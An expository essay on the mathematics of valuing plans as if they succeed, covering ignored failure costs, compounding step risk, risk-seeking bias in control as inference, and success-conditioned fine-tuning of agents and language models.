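# Planning conditional on success and the biases it builds into agents

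## What it means to value a plan on the assumption that it works

Planning conditional on success means judging a plan by how good its result would be if it worked, while ignoring how likely it is to fail and how bad failure would be. People do this when they budget for a renovation as though every tradesman will arrive on the agreed day. Computer agents do it when their designers give them an objective that counts only successful runs, or train them only on records of success. This is often harmless, but sometimes it makes the worse of two plans look better, and we can use simple arithmetic to work out when.

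*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) gives the example of someone who has an expensive ticket for a concert in another city and remembers it only on the day. A hired business jet will almost certainly arrive in time but costs a great deal. A regular airline is much cheaper, but the route has a layover, and missing the connection means missing the concert. Kolobov and colleagues conclude that a rational traveller takes the airline, because missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket.

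A traveller who compared the two trips only on the assumption that both went well would make the same choice, since both end at the concert and one is cheaper. If the traveller were the soloist, whose absence would cancel the concert, the successful trips would be the same as before and the airline would still be cheaper. The only change is that failing to arrive would be worse, which a comparison of successful trips leaves out.

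A plan's *success-conditioned value* is its expected worth given that it succeeds. Its *full expected value* is its expected worth over all outcomes, including failures. Expected worth is the average worth of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

### The arithmetic of leaving failure out

Let p be the chance that a plan succeeds, S its expected worth given success, and F its expected worth given failure. Every outcome is either a success or a failure, so the full expected value V is the average worth of the successes, weighted by how often they happen, plus the average worth of the failures, weighted in the same way:

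V = pS + (1 − p)F

A planner who uses S in place of V is therefore wrong by

S − V = S − pS − (1 − p)F = (1 − p)(S − F)

The error is the chance of failure multiplied by the distance between succeeding and failing. A small chance of failure does not keep the product small if the distance is large enough. Take two plans with the same reliability:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, p | 0.98 | 0.98 |
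| Worth if it succeeds, S | 12 | 10 |
| Worth if it fails, F | −500 | −10 |
| pS | 11.76 | 9.80 |
| Full expected value, V | 1.76 | 9.60 |
| Error, S − V | 10.24 | 0.40 |

A planner who ranks plans by S picks A. A planner who multiplies each S by its p to account for the chance of failure also picks A, by 11.76 to 9.80. But B's expected value is more than five times A's. Multiplying S by p treats F as zero, and Plan A loses 500 when it fails. With these stakes, and equal reliability for both plans, A is the better choice only when the chance of failure is below 1 in 246.

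Frequent, cheap failures can produce an error of about the same size. Penn State's *Expected Value Analysis (Economic Risk Analysis)*, a course text, works through a one-dollar bet on a casino wheel where 4 of the 54 slots win. A win pays 10 dollars and returns the stake. The success-conditioned value is 10 dollars and the full expected value is a loss of about 19 cents, so the error is about 10.19 dollars. Almost nobody would overlook failure at the wheel, because it happens 93% of the time. Plan A's error is slightly larger, but it comes from a failure that a planner might go years without seeing.

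Computer scientists usually study both shortcuts in a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions whose results are partly random. Piribauer and Baier (2019), in *Partial and Conditional Expectations in Markov Decision Processes with Integer Weights*, call S the conditional expectation and pS the partial expectation, which counts every run that misses the goal as zero. They point out that an agent maximising pS still has a reason to reach the goal often, whereas an agent maximising S may reach it very rarely.

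In one of their examples, a player's total rises by 1 or falls by 2 each round, with equal chances, and the player stops on reaching a target k. The chance of reaching it is 1/Φ^k, where Φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. A target of 10 has a success-conditioned value of 10 but less than a 1% chance of success. A target of 100 has a value of 100, and S keeps rising with k, so it has no maximum. The partial expectation is more sensible and peaks at k = 2, with a value of about 0.76. But it still overstates the game's value, because a player who never reaches the target keeps losing an average of half a point a round forever, and the partial expectation counts that loss as zero.

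Maximising S can also favour failing on purpose. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) describes a process that half the time carries the agent to the goal with a reward r. In the other half, the agent can go straight to the goal with no reward or keep taking a gamble that eventually ends in failure. If it goes straight to the goal, every run succeeds and the average reward is r/2. If it always keeps gambling, the runs in that half all fail and drop out of the average, so the success-conditioned value doubles to r while the success rate falls from 100% to 50%.

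Ranking by S can still put the options in the right order. Because V = S − (1 − p)(S − F), it does so whenever the subtracted amount is the same for every option, as it is when all the options have the same p and the same S − F. If Plan A's failure were worth −8, its S − F would be 20, the same as Plan B's, and A would rightly rank first. The order also holds if the subtracted amounts differ by less than the gap in S. Between A and B that gap is 2, but the subtracted amounts differ by 9.84, so ranking by S puts them in the wrong order.

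Ranking options by pS is exact if failure leaves the planner equally badly off under every option. We can then measure worth from that common level, which makes F zero.

### How small risks compound

In these formulas, p is the probability that the whole plan works, but people usually know the reliability of single steps. If a plan works only when all its N steps work, and each step works with probability q independently of the others, then p = q^N. With twenty steps and q = 0.98, p is about 0.67. If Plans A and B each had twenty such steps and the same S and F as before, their success-conditioned values would stay at 12 and 10, but their full values would fall to about −158 and 3.4.

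If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, the chance of a faultless run drops below one half at 69 steps, as Wang, Wen and colleagues note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula to show that once a language model's steps are already reliable, a small further gain in reliability greatly lengthens the tasks it can complete. Raising the probability per step from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the length at which a faultless run has even odds from 69 steps to 693.

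Researchers disagree about how well the formula describes real agents. The research organisation METR tests agents on tasks and measures each task's length by the time a human needs for it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure per human-minute fitted METR's results well. On that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ord now thinks the risk declines as a task goes on.

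Zhao shows that a curve of success against task length cannot establish whether the risk of failure per minute changes during a task. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier kind, so the overall risk appears to decline even when it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task help separate these cases, and in one release of METR's data they are evidence against a constant or falling risk for five leading models. That result relies on assumptions that the data cannot verify, and in another release the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times.

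The larger weakness of q^N is that it treats every error as final. Wang and colleagues sketch a model in which an error leaves a run contaminated, and each later step may repair it or turn it into lasting failure. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 3% chance of a new error and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. About one run in ten survives 100 steps if the agent never repairs anything, but about six in ten survive if it has a 25% chance of repairing a contaminated run at each step. The method in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) relies on the same principle, splitting the task into the smallest possible pieces and dealing with errors piece by piece. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful null model that nobody has confirmed as a law. That seems right, and a planner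 who knows nothing about recovery can start from it.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

Much of the research on this subject comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *trajectory* is one complete run of situations and actions, and its *return* is the total reward along it. Many papers, including *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), discount later rewards, giving them less weight in the return. The *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced a set of recorded trajectories, and it may differ from the policy a learner is trying to find.

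An environment is *stochastic* if the same action in the same situation can lead to different results. Without randomness, a fixed sequence of actions that worked once will work again from the same start, so its success-conditioned value equals its full expected value. In a stochastic environment, a good return may be due as much to luck as to the actions. Someone who sees Plan A succeed and earn 12 has seen the result that occurs 98% of the time, but has learned nothing about the size of the loss in the other 2%.

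### Three ways the assumption enters

Sometimes the assumption is built into the formula for value. Kolobov and colleagues consider climbers on Mount Everest who assign an infinite cost to their own deaths. Every route carries some risk of death, so every route has infinite expected cost, and the climbers can't use expected cost to rank them. The researchers propose finding the plans with the highest chance of reaching the goal, then choosing the one with the lowest cost among them. As *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) explains, the cost in that second step covers only the runs that reach the target, and the rest count as zero. This omission is deliberate and fairly safe, because the first step already selects for the chance of success. Without that first step, it would be the error in the Plan A example. Where failure has a finite cost F, adding (1 − p)F back into the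 formula corrects the error.

The assumption can also come in through data. In a thousand recorded trajectories of Plan A, typically 980 earn 12 and 20 lose 500, for an average of 1.76. If the failures are deleted, the average rises to 12. No formula can recover the original average from the remaining records, because they contain neither the failure rate nor the size of the losses. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that passed a filter. It also affects historical records that only survivors leave.

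Machine learning developers apply such a filter on purpose. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) describes a widely used procedure in which developers collect trajectories, select those that achieved the desired outcome, and train a policy to imitate the actions in them. Russo proves that the exact form of this procedure cannot make performance worse, but performance here means success as the developers defined it. If a Plan A run and a Plan B run both count simply as failures, the filter removes both the loss of 500 and the loss of 10. Developers can address this by keeping the failed runs and their losses, or at least by recording how many runs failed and how badly.

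A planner with the right formula and complete records can still go wrong by imagining only one course of events. A driver who plans to have the brakes repaired and then cross a mountain pass is imagining that the repair will work. It may be faulty, and how much that matters depends on how likely a faulty repair is and how it would affect the rest of the trip. The driver's mistake is failing to consider p and F at all, rather than miscalculating them. Psychologists study a related habit, the planning fallacy, in people's forecasts of when they will finish their own projects. The obvious correction is to list specific ways the plan could fail and estimate the probability and consequences of each.

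### Two other sources of disappointment

A plan can fall short of its estimate even when the estimate fully accounted for the chance of failure. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all truly worth zero, and their estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate will average 0.85, because it belongs to the option with the most favorable error.

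The effect shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put the expected disappointment at 0.54 when neighbouring true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original article gave 0.22 and 0.00 because of a mistake in the simulation. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment, which usually moves each estimate toward what one would have expected before the analysis, and moves noisier estimates further. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that the search for the best policy can exploit a model's prediction errors and end with a policy whose predicted value is far above its true value.

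Success-conditioned valuation differs from the optimizer's curse because it causes errors even under perfect information. If the planner knows p, S and F exactly for every option, there is no noise to cause the curse. But a planner who values plans by S will still overvalue Plan A by 10.24, even if A is the only plan available. In practice, the two can occur together when someone picks the highest of several noisy estimates of S.

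Misjudging p is different again. Suppose a planner uses the full formula but believes that both plans succeed 999 times in 1,000. Plan A then seems worth 11.49 and Plan B 9.98, so the planner chooses A, using the correct method with the wrong value of p. Better evidence about p would correct this mistake, but it would not help someone who ranks plans by S, because p does not appear in that calculation. That person may correctly say that the plan has a 2% chance of failing and still choose as if it had none.

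### Measuring the worst outcomes

The full expected value weights each failure by its probability and adds no penalty for risk. An agent that maximises it is indifferent, in Rawat's example, between a certain 100 and a coin flip for 0 or 200. Many decision makers want extra protection against *tail risk*, the danger of rare, very bad outcomes. The usual measure is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average of the worst outcomes that make up a chosen fraction α of the total probability. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) credits Rockafellar and Uryasev with introducing CVaR for general loss distributions in 2002.

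*Return Capping* (2025) gives the exact definition for returns. The value at risk at level x, VaR_x, is the smallest number z such that the return is z or lower with probability at least x. CVaR averages these values over all levels from 0 to α:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_x dx

If S and F in the example are the only two returns each plan can give, the worst 5% of cases for Plan A are the 2% that lose 500 and another 3% that earn 12, so its CVaR is (0.02 × −500 + 0.03 × 12) / 0.05 = −192.8. The same calculation gives 2 for Plan B. The common shortcut of averaging all returns at or below VaR_α is valid only for continuous distributions. Here it would include every outcome of Plan A and give the ordinary mean, 1.76.

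CVaR measures the worst cases in a plan's distribution of outcomes, while success-conditioned value measures only the runs that worked. Even a risk-neutral agent would reject Plan A, because its expected value is lower than Plan B's. CVaR matters more when two plans have similar means but very different worst cases. It is also hard to estimate, because few observations fall in the far tail. Someone who watches 50 runs of Plan A has a 36% chance of seeing no failures, and would then estimate its CVaR at 12.

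## Mathematical results on planning that treats success as already observed

Control as inference is a way of planning in which the planner supposes that it has already succeeded and infers which actions probably led there. Levine's (2018) tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains that the method is appealing because it lets programmers use the many approximation techniques that statisticians have built for inference. The method finds good plans in an environment without randomness, but in a stochastic one its exact form overestimates the probability of lucky outcomes.

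### Supposing that every step was optimal

Levine's construction attaches to each time step a variable O, which equals 1 if the step was "optimal" and 0 if it was not. The chance that it equals 1 rises exponentially with the reward r for taking action a in situation s:

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

A step with reward 0 is certain to count as optimal, a step with reward −1 has a 37% chance, and a step with reward −5 has a 0.7% chance. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no reward can be above zero. The designer can ensure this by subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward.

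The planner assumes, without observing O, that it was 1 at every step, and applies Bayes' rule with a prior that makes all actions equally likely. The inferred probability of a trajectory is then proportional to the probability that the environment produces it, multiplied by the exponential of its total reward. In a deterministic environment, the first factor is the same for every possible trajectory, so the one with the highest reward is the most probable. When the environment is random, a trajectory can also have a high inferred probability because the agent was lucky.

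### The exponential backup

To choose an action, the planner needs the probability that this step and all later ones will be optimal. Write that probability as exp Q(s, a) once the action is known, and as exp V(s) before it is. The present step is optimal with probability exp(r). The chance that the rest will be optimal is the average of exp V(s′) over the possible next situations s′. Multiplying the two and taking natural logarithms gives

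Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

The ordinary rule in reinforcement learning, the Bellman backup, is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

Both rules calculate the values of earlier situations from those of later ones, and they agree when the next situation is certain. Otherwise, the exponential rule gives a result at least as high as the ordinary one, because exponentiation gives larger values more weight in the average.

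Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action that leads to a situation worth 5 and a gamble that leads to 10 with probability 0.1 and to −10 otherwise. Neither action has an immediate reward. (The positive values do no harm here, since subtracting 10 from every value lowers every result by 10.) The ordinary rule values the gamble at its mean:

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8

The exponential rule gives

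log(0.1e¹⁰ + 0.9e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 7.7

The gamble now looks better than the safe action. Under exact inference, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q, so it gambles about 94% of the time.

The size of the loss barely affects the exponential value. If losing were worth −1,000, the mean would fall to −899, but the exponential value would still be about 7.7. It cannot fall below the best outcome's value plus the logarithm of its probability, which here is 10 − 2.3. Even if the chance of winning were one in a million, this lower bound would be only 13.8 below the value of the prize. Levine warns that an agent using this rule may take extremely risky actions as long as they have some chance of a high reward.

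Plans A and B from the previous section show the same fault. Their values under the exponential rule are 11.98 and 9.98, almost exactly their success-conditioned values, so an agent using the rule picks A, although B has the higher full expected value.

### Tilted probabilities

Bayes' rule changes the planner's beliefs about the environment as well as about the actions. If every later step was optimal, then the next situation was probably a good one:

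p(s′ | s, a, later steps optimal) ∝ p(s′ | s, a) exp V(s′)

For the gamble, this raises the chance of winning from 10% to near certainty, with about a 1 in 54 million chance of losing. Levine explains the result as assuming that the agent controls the environment as well as its own actions, with a penalty for moving the environment away from its true behaviour.

An identity in *Risk-Entropic Flow Matching* (2025), a paper on training generative models, makes the penalty exact. Let p be the true probabilities of the next situation and q any other set of probabilities for it. Then

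log E_p[exp V] = max over q of { E_q[V] − KL(q‖p) }

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from p. If the planner sets the chance of winning to 1, the expected value is 10 and the divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.3. The difference is the 7.7 found above. So exact inference values the gamble at its success-conditioned value of 10, minus a charge of 2.3 for assuming the luck. The loss of 10 has all but disappeared from the calculation.

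Other researchers have skewed probabilities on purpose to imitate people. *Human irrationality* (2021) studies how well a program can infer what people want from what they do. Adjusting one parameter in one direction makes a simulated person more and more certain that good transitions will happen, and adjusting it in the other direction makes the person pessimistic.

### Temperature

Many versions of the method include a temperature α, which sets how sharply the probability of "optimal" depends on reward: p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r/α). In the original units of reward, the backup becomes

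Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + α log E[exp(V(s′)/α)]

The identity above still holds, except that the charge is now α × KL(q‖p). The temperature is therefore the price of assuming good luck. When it is high, the planner keeps to the true probabilities and gets the mean, and when it is low, the planner can assume the best case almost for free. With the values of the outcomes held fixed, the gamble comes out as follows:

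| Temperature α | Value of the gamble | Inferred chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.77 | almost 1 |
| 1 | 7.70 | almost 1 |
| 5 | −0.75 | 0.86 |
| 10 | −5.06 | 0.45 |
| 100 | −7.81 | 0.12 |

The safe action is worth 5 at every temperature, so exact inference favours the gamble whenever α is below about 2.17.

As Levine notes, a designer can get the same effect by rescaling the rewards. Dividing them all by 10 is equivalent to raising α from 1 to 10. An agent that uses exact inference may therefore refuse a gamble when its designer counts rewards in dollars but accept it when the designer counts them in cents. An agent that maximises expected value makes the same choice in either unit.

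Designers often lower the temperature to make an agent act less randomly. This is harmless in a deterministic environment, because the agent's behaviour approaches that of an ordinary optimal planner, but it makes the agent more reckless in a stochastic environment with the exponential backup.

### A single pass-or-fail goal

Conditioning on success still ranks actions correctly when the agent has one goal and a run counts as optimal if and only if it reaches that goal. Then exp V is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, so its average is the probability of success. The backup takes the logarithm of that probability, which leaves the order unchanged. If the goal in the example is to finish with a positive value, the safe action succeeds with probability 1 and the gamble with probability 0.1. Their exact-inference values are 0 and −2.3, so the safe action ranks first.

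The actions also keep their order when failure has a finite value, provided that they all share the same two possible outcomes. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, considers two actions that each give a reward of either 1 or 0. If an action gives 1 with probability p, its average exponentiated reward is 1 + (e − 1)p, which rises with p. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, exact inference picks the better action 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% when each action's average reward is exponentiated instead. Exact inference goes badly wrong only when the possible rewards differ between actions, because exponentiation then inflates the largest reward.

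Three limits remain even with a pass-or-fail goal. Exact inference picks actions in proportion to their chances of success, so in the example it would still gamble one time in eleven. It also computes those chances as though the agent will act at random from then on, so it can favour a route where mistakes matter less over one that a competent agent would complete more often. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) shows that exact inference does make optimal choices for such goals if the environment is deterministic. Finally, the inferred future is too optimistic, because conditioning on success leaves out the gambles that lost. A planner can use the inferred probabilities to rank actions, but should not use them to decide how much to set aside for losses.

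Russo also distinguishes weighting trajectories exponentially from conditioning on a definite success. Programs that copy successful trajectories do the latter.

### Holding the environment at its true probabilities

Levine's correction allows the planner to infer the actions but not the luck. The planner looks for a distribution over trajectories of the form

q(trajectory) = p(s₁) × product over t of p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) q(aₜ | sₜ)

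The starting situation and the transitions keep their true probabilities p, and only the policy q(a | s) can vary. Among these distributions, the planner chooses the one with the smallest KL divergence from the trajectories inferred by exact conditioning. The transition probabilities appear in both distributions and cancel, which leaves the planner to maximise

E_q[ Σ ( r(s, a) − log q(a | s) ) ]

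This is the expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its actions are. Solving it backwards from the last step gives Q = r + E[V(s′)], where E[V(s′)] is the ordinary average of V over next situations. The gamble is worth −8 again, and the agent takes it about twice in a million choices.

Statisticians call this kind of restricted approximation structured variational inference. Levine finds it a little unsatisfying because it departs from the convenient framework of exact inference. But the restriction is easy to defend, since an agent can choose its actions but not the chance outcomes that follow.

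The corrected agent is risk-neutral, not cautious. Apart from the entropy term, it values a plan by its expected return, so a designer who wants protection against tail risk has to add it separately.

The entropy term also has a separate effect. In another of Tolpin's examples, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. The other gives no reward and has an even chance of returning the agent to the same choice. An agent that maximises reward plus entropy takes the rewarded action only 55% of the time, because each return brings another random choice and so more entropy. If the agent instead picked a fixed rule at random at the start, with probability proportional to the exponential of the rule's expected return, it would take the rewarded action 73% of the time. Lowering the temperature shrinks this effect, and doesn't make the agent reckless when the transitions are held at their true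 probabilities.

### Reversing the sign

The same mathematics can produce caution. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, keep the transitions at their true probabilities, as Levine does, but replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes it. A parameter η selects the member of the family. They work with costs, but in terms of reward their backup is

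Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − (1/η) log E[exp(−η V(s′))]

When η is close to zero, this is roughly the mean minus η/2 times the variance, so the rule penalises uncertainty when η is positive and rewards it when η is negative. As η approaches 0, the rule becomes Levine's corrected backup, and as η approaches −1, it becomes the exponential backup of exact inference. At η = 1, the gamble is worth about −9.9, close to its worst outcome. True transition probabilities therefore give risk neutrality only when combined with the KL divergence. In a deterministic environment, η does not affect the best policy.

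*Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues, 2021) traces this kind of control to Jacobson, who applied it to linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. Unlike the standard controller for such systems, Jacobson's takes the amount of noise into account. Sign conventions differ between papers. A positive parameter means caution in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026), but the opposite in Watson and colleagues.

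Caution of this kind takes a lot of data to learn. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) proves that in the hardest environments, the number of practice runs needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows as exp(|β|G), where β is the risk parameter and G is the largest total reward possible in one run. At |β| = 1, raising G from 10 to 20 multiplies this factor by about 22,000. The paper also gives an algorithm that needs little more than this minimum number of runs. In the environments constructed for the cautious case, failures are exponentially rare but strongly affect a policy's value, so the learner needs an enormous number of runs to measure them.

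### Later work on the same constraint

Researchers have used the phrase "planning as inference" for several different calculations. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that these share one objective and differ only in how they count entropy. The version that they identify as planning picks the policy with the highest value of

(1/λ) log E[exp(λR)]

where R is the total reward and λ is the inverse of the temperature. This is still risk-seeking for any λ above zero. As λ shrinks to zero, the problem turns into maximising expected reward, and the next situations have to follow their true probabilities. Levine's restriction thus appears as the limit in which assuming luck becomes infinitely expensive.

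They also tested the methods on 5,000 small random problems with an all-or-nothing reward at the end. Their approximate planning method estimated values and chose actions better than every other method when the environment was highly random. When it was nearly deterministic, some older types of inference did better.

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes agents that seek both preferred outcomes and information. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) shows that it fits the same scheme, with extra entropy terms that account for the search for information. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) compares three agents: one with no entropy correction, one with the planning correction of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, and one with the full active inference objective.

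In one test, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the squares around it. The uncorrected agent succeeded in 4% of runs and the other two in 89%. Nuijten and colleagues describe the task as mainly navigation, so the results provide little evidence about how the agents treat luck.

Their Reactivity Maze is more informative. The agent can take a safe exit worth 0.33 or head for one of two goals, where the right one pays 1 and the wrong one costs 1. A cue reveals which is right. Over 200 runs the results were:

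| | Visited the cue | Took the safe exit | Reached the right goal | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.33 |
| Planning correction | 0% | 64% | 17% | 0.18 |
| Active inference | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |

Guessing blindly between the goals gives an average reward of zero, so an agent that never looks at the cue and maximises expected reward should always take the safe exit. The agent with the planning correction often guessed anyway. Nuijten and colleagues say that this correction essentially makes inference maximise expected reward. According to the theorem of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, it does so only as λ approaches zero. At λ = 1, the corrected objective would still value the earlier gamble at 7.7. A remaining preference for risk would explain the guesses, although imperfect optimisation could have caused some of them.

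Tolpin avoids the problem by averaging a policy's return over all possible random outcomes before exponentiating it to get the policy's weight, rather than after. His algorithm simulates several candidate policies side by side and keeps the ones that collect the most reward, which could easily favour a candidate that was merely lucky. To prevent this, he gives candidates the same random outcome when they take the same action in the same place.

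He tested the safeguard on a slippery grid where the agent moves as intended only half the time and starts near both a goal with a reward of 5 and a swamp with a penalty of 5. When all candidates shared the same luck, the agent mostly stepped away from the swamp first. When each candidate had its own luck, the agent frequently took the shortest path to the goal and risked slipping into the swamp.

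All these corrections require the true probabilities, which an agent may have to learn. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) prove that when agents learn as they act, control as inference can fall short of the best policy by an amount that, in some environments, grows in proportion to the number of runs. It explores too little because it does not account for uncertainty about the environment. Standard active inference has the same weakness because its bonus for gaining information fades too quickly. If the bonus is based on the square root of the information gained, the shortfall grows only roughly as the square root of the number of steps, provided the agent's simplified picture of the environment is exact.

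*Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) considers an agent that chooses repeatedly among options whose hidden quality changes over time. Optimism about luck gives this agent a reason to try options it is unsure of, because supposing that the future will go well gives extra weight to the possibility that an option is good. A disappointing try yields one poor payoff and gives the agent information for later choices. That is worthwhile when failures do little harm, but it would be a poor reason to try Plan A.

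## Mathematical results on copying successful attempts

Control as inference uses a model of the environment to infer which actions are likely, given that the agent succeeds. Developers can get a similar answer without a model by training a policy to imitate recorded successes, which Russo calls success conditioning. Russo's guarantee implies that imitating these successes won't teach the policy to gamble, even though some of them were lucky, provided that "success" means what the developer really wants. The usual problem is that the training hardly changes the policy.

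The method is common in fine-tuning, the further training of a language model already trained on general text. Developers have the model answer questions whose answers can be checked, discard the wrong answers and train on the rest. Russo lists Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 among the language models whose developers have used it. Robots have also learned from their own successful practice. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for agents in the physical world, the developers generated four answers to each question and kept about a million that passed their filters, the first of which was correctness. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls the method standard for training language-model agents.

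A closely related method is the return-conditioned policy. Developers train the policy on all the trajectories, each labelled with its return, and then condition it on a high return so that it produces the actions that accompanied high returns.

### What the copy does

Suppose that every run ends in success or failure. In this section, Q(s, a) is the probability that the behaviour policy π₀ succeeds after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is its probability of success before it chooses an action. (In the previous section these letters stood for logarithms of similar probabilities.) The success-conditioned policy π₊ takes each action as often as it occurs in the successful runs that pass through the situation. By Bayes' rule,

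π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

When developers delete the failed attempts, an action that succeeds twice as often as the average makes up twice as large a share of the remaining attempts as it did of the original ones. An action that works only one time in ten loses nine tenths of its attempts, so a lucky win does not make it look reliable.

Russo's main example is a two-armed bandit, a single choice between two slot machines. Arm 1 succeeds in 49.5% of pulls and arm 2 in 50.5%. The behaviour policy picks each half the time and succeeds half the time. Among its successes, 49.5% came from arm 1 and 50.5% from arm 2, so the copy chooses them in those proportions. Its success rate is

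0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005

The best policy always pulls arm 2 and succeeds 50.5% of the time. One round of copying has closed 1% of the gap.

### Action-influence

How much a round of copying gains depends on how much the choice of action affects the chance of success. Russo measures this with *action-influence*, the squared coefficient of variation of the success rates:

I(s) = ( standard deviation of Q(s, a) / mean of Q(s, a) )²

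Both the mean and the standard deviation weight each action by how often π₀ takes it. In the bandit, the action-influence is I = (0.005/0.5)² = 0.0001, and one round raises the success rate by the same fraction. If the arms had succeeded 10% and 90% of the time, I would have been 0.64, and one round would have raised the success rate from 50% to 82%.

Because the measure is relative to the mean, the same difference in success rates gives a higher value on hard tasks. Two arms that succeed 0.5% and 1.5% of the time differ by one percentage point, as Russo's do, but their action-influence is 0.25. One round of copying raises their average success rate from 1% to 1.25%.

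Action-influence is zero if the behaviour policy always does the same thing. A developer who collects runs from a nearly deterministic agent will learn little by copying its successes, however many there are.

### The trust-region theorem

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms improve a policy within a trust region, a limit on how far the new policy may move from the old one. They limit the change because their estimates of which actions are good come from the old policy's behaviour and become unreliable far from it. Russo proves that success conditioning exactly solves a trust-region optimization problem, although its users never explicitly formulate one.

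The quantity to maximise is the gain from letting the new policy π choose one action and then returning to the old policy, added up over the situations that the old policy visits:

Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a | s) [ Q(s, a) − V(s) ]

Here d(s) is the average number of visits to s in a run. The limit is

Σₛ d⁺(s) χ²(π ‖ π₀) ≤ Σₛ d⁺(s) I(s)

where d⁺(s) counts visits in successful runs only, and χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures the change in the policy at s:

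χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ ( π(a | s) − π₀(a | s) )² / π₀(a | s)

The proof rearranges the formula for π₊ to show that the relative change in each action's share, π₊/π₀ − 1, equals the action's relative advantage, (Q − V)/V. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no other change of the same overall size can match the advantages better, so π₊ gains the most that the limit allows.

At every situation, three quantities are then exactly equal:

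expected advantage of π₊ / V(s) = χ²(π₊ ‖ π₀) = I(s)

The first is the relative gain from choosing one action with π₊ and then returning to π₀. Following π₊ for the rest of the run gains at least as much, because every later choice is also at least as good on average. Exact copying therefore cannot lower the success rate.

Developers can also use the identity to estimate how much training improved a model without any new runs. They compare the two models' action probabilities along the successful runs they already have and average the chi-squared divergence. To first order, this average gives the expected relative gain, so a trained model whose action probabilities have barely changed has improved very little.

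In most trust-region methods the developer chooses the size of the region, but here the data determine it. The region also has an unusual shape, because chi-squared divergence heavily penalizes adopting actions that the old policy rarely took and only lightly penalizes dropping actions that it took often. If the old policy took some action once in a million choices, a chi-squared limit of 1 lets the new policy take that action about 0.1% of the time, while a limit of 1 on the KL divergence of the new policy from the old would allow about 9.5%. That comparison holds the size of the region fixed, but in copying the size varies with the data. If the rare action is the only one that ever succeeds, action-influence is enormous and the copy takes that action every time.

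### Luck that imitation cannot reproduce

A successful run results from both the agent's decisions and what the environment did, but training can copy only the decisions. Suppose an agent calls an outside service that answers half the time. The agent completes its task in 90% of the runs where the service answers and in 10% of the others. The service therefore answered in 90% of the successful runs, but it will still answer only half the time when the trained agent is deployed.

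The visits in successful data, d⁺, therefore differ from the visits that π₊ will make. This does not affect the exact policy, because the proportions of actions within each situation are right even if the situation is rare in the data. A real learner only approximates π₊, and the approximation is likely to be worst where there are the fewest examples, which here means the runs in which the service is down.

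Russo bounds the damage. Let Δ be the amount by which the trained policy's prediction loss on successful runs exceeds that of π₊, added up over a whole run. Let M be the largest ratio, over all situations, of how often π₊ visits a situation to how often the successful data do. (Russo's main text prints this ratio upside down, but the proof needs it this way round.) Then the success rates of the trained policy and of π₊ differ by at most

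√(MΔ/2)

In the example, M is 5 because the service is down in 50% of future runs but in only 10% of the successful records. An excess loss of 0.02 could then cause a drop of up to 22 percentage points, compared with 10 if M were 1.

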